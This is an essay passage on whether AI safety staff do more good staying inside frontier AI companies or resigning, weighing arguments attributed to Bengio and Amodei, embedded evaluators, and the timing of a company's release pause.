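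On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, went further than Coxon in a post titled "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". There is a reasonable case for this advice. Safety staff make a company's products more usable and its promises more believable, which may help it move faster. If they can only advise, the company gets these benefits without having to follow their judgement. If they left, they could advise a regulator or publish findings that the company would prefer to keep private.

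In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that careful people should be among those building AI, because the size of the risk depends on how developers build it. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", one company adopts a good practice and its competitors copy it to attract staff and customers. He says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which Anthropic practice had persuaded them, and that after a few did so, those companies became much more interested in that practice.

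Amodei runs a company that needs these recruits, and he gives no figures. But companies plausibly do change their practices to attract staff. If they do, that also supports Bengio, because they should also respond when good candidates refuse to join, or when employees leave and explain why. Amodei's argument is therefore better evidence that skilled staff have bargaining power than that they should use it from inside a company.

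The strongest reason to stay inside a company is access to information. Participants in Rakova and colleagues' workshop pointed out that internal reviewers have better access, while outsiders can apply pressure with less fear of the consequences. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent people with access similar to an employee's, who might combine an insider's information with an outsider's freedom to apply pressure. They would still need someone with decision rights to act on what they find.

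Whether to resign also depends on the job. A Responsible Scaling Officer who resigns gives up a formal say over the next model and may be replaced by someone more compliant. A safety researcher whose advice the company regularly ignores gives up much less. When someone like Coxon leaves, the company loses work on making models more capable, so the usual worry that leaving weakens safety from within hardly applies.

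Anthropic announced its pause in releases 12 weeks after Coxon resigned. People who left may have influenced the decision, as may those who stayed and argued for a pause, but the company may also have been responding to the summer's security incidents. Only a record of the discussions that led to the pause could show whose arguments mattered.
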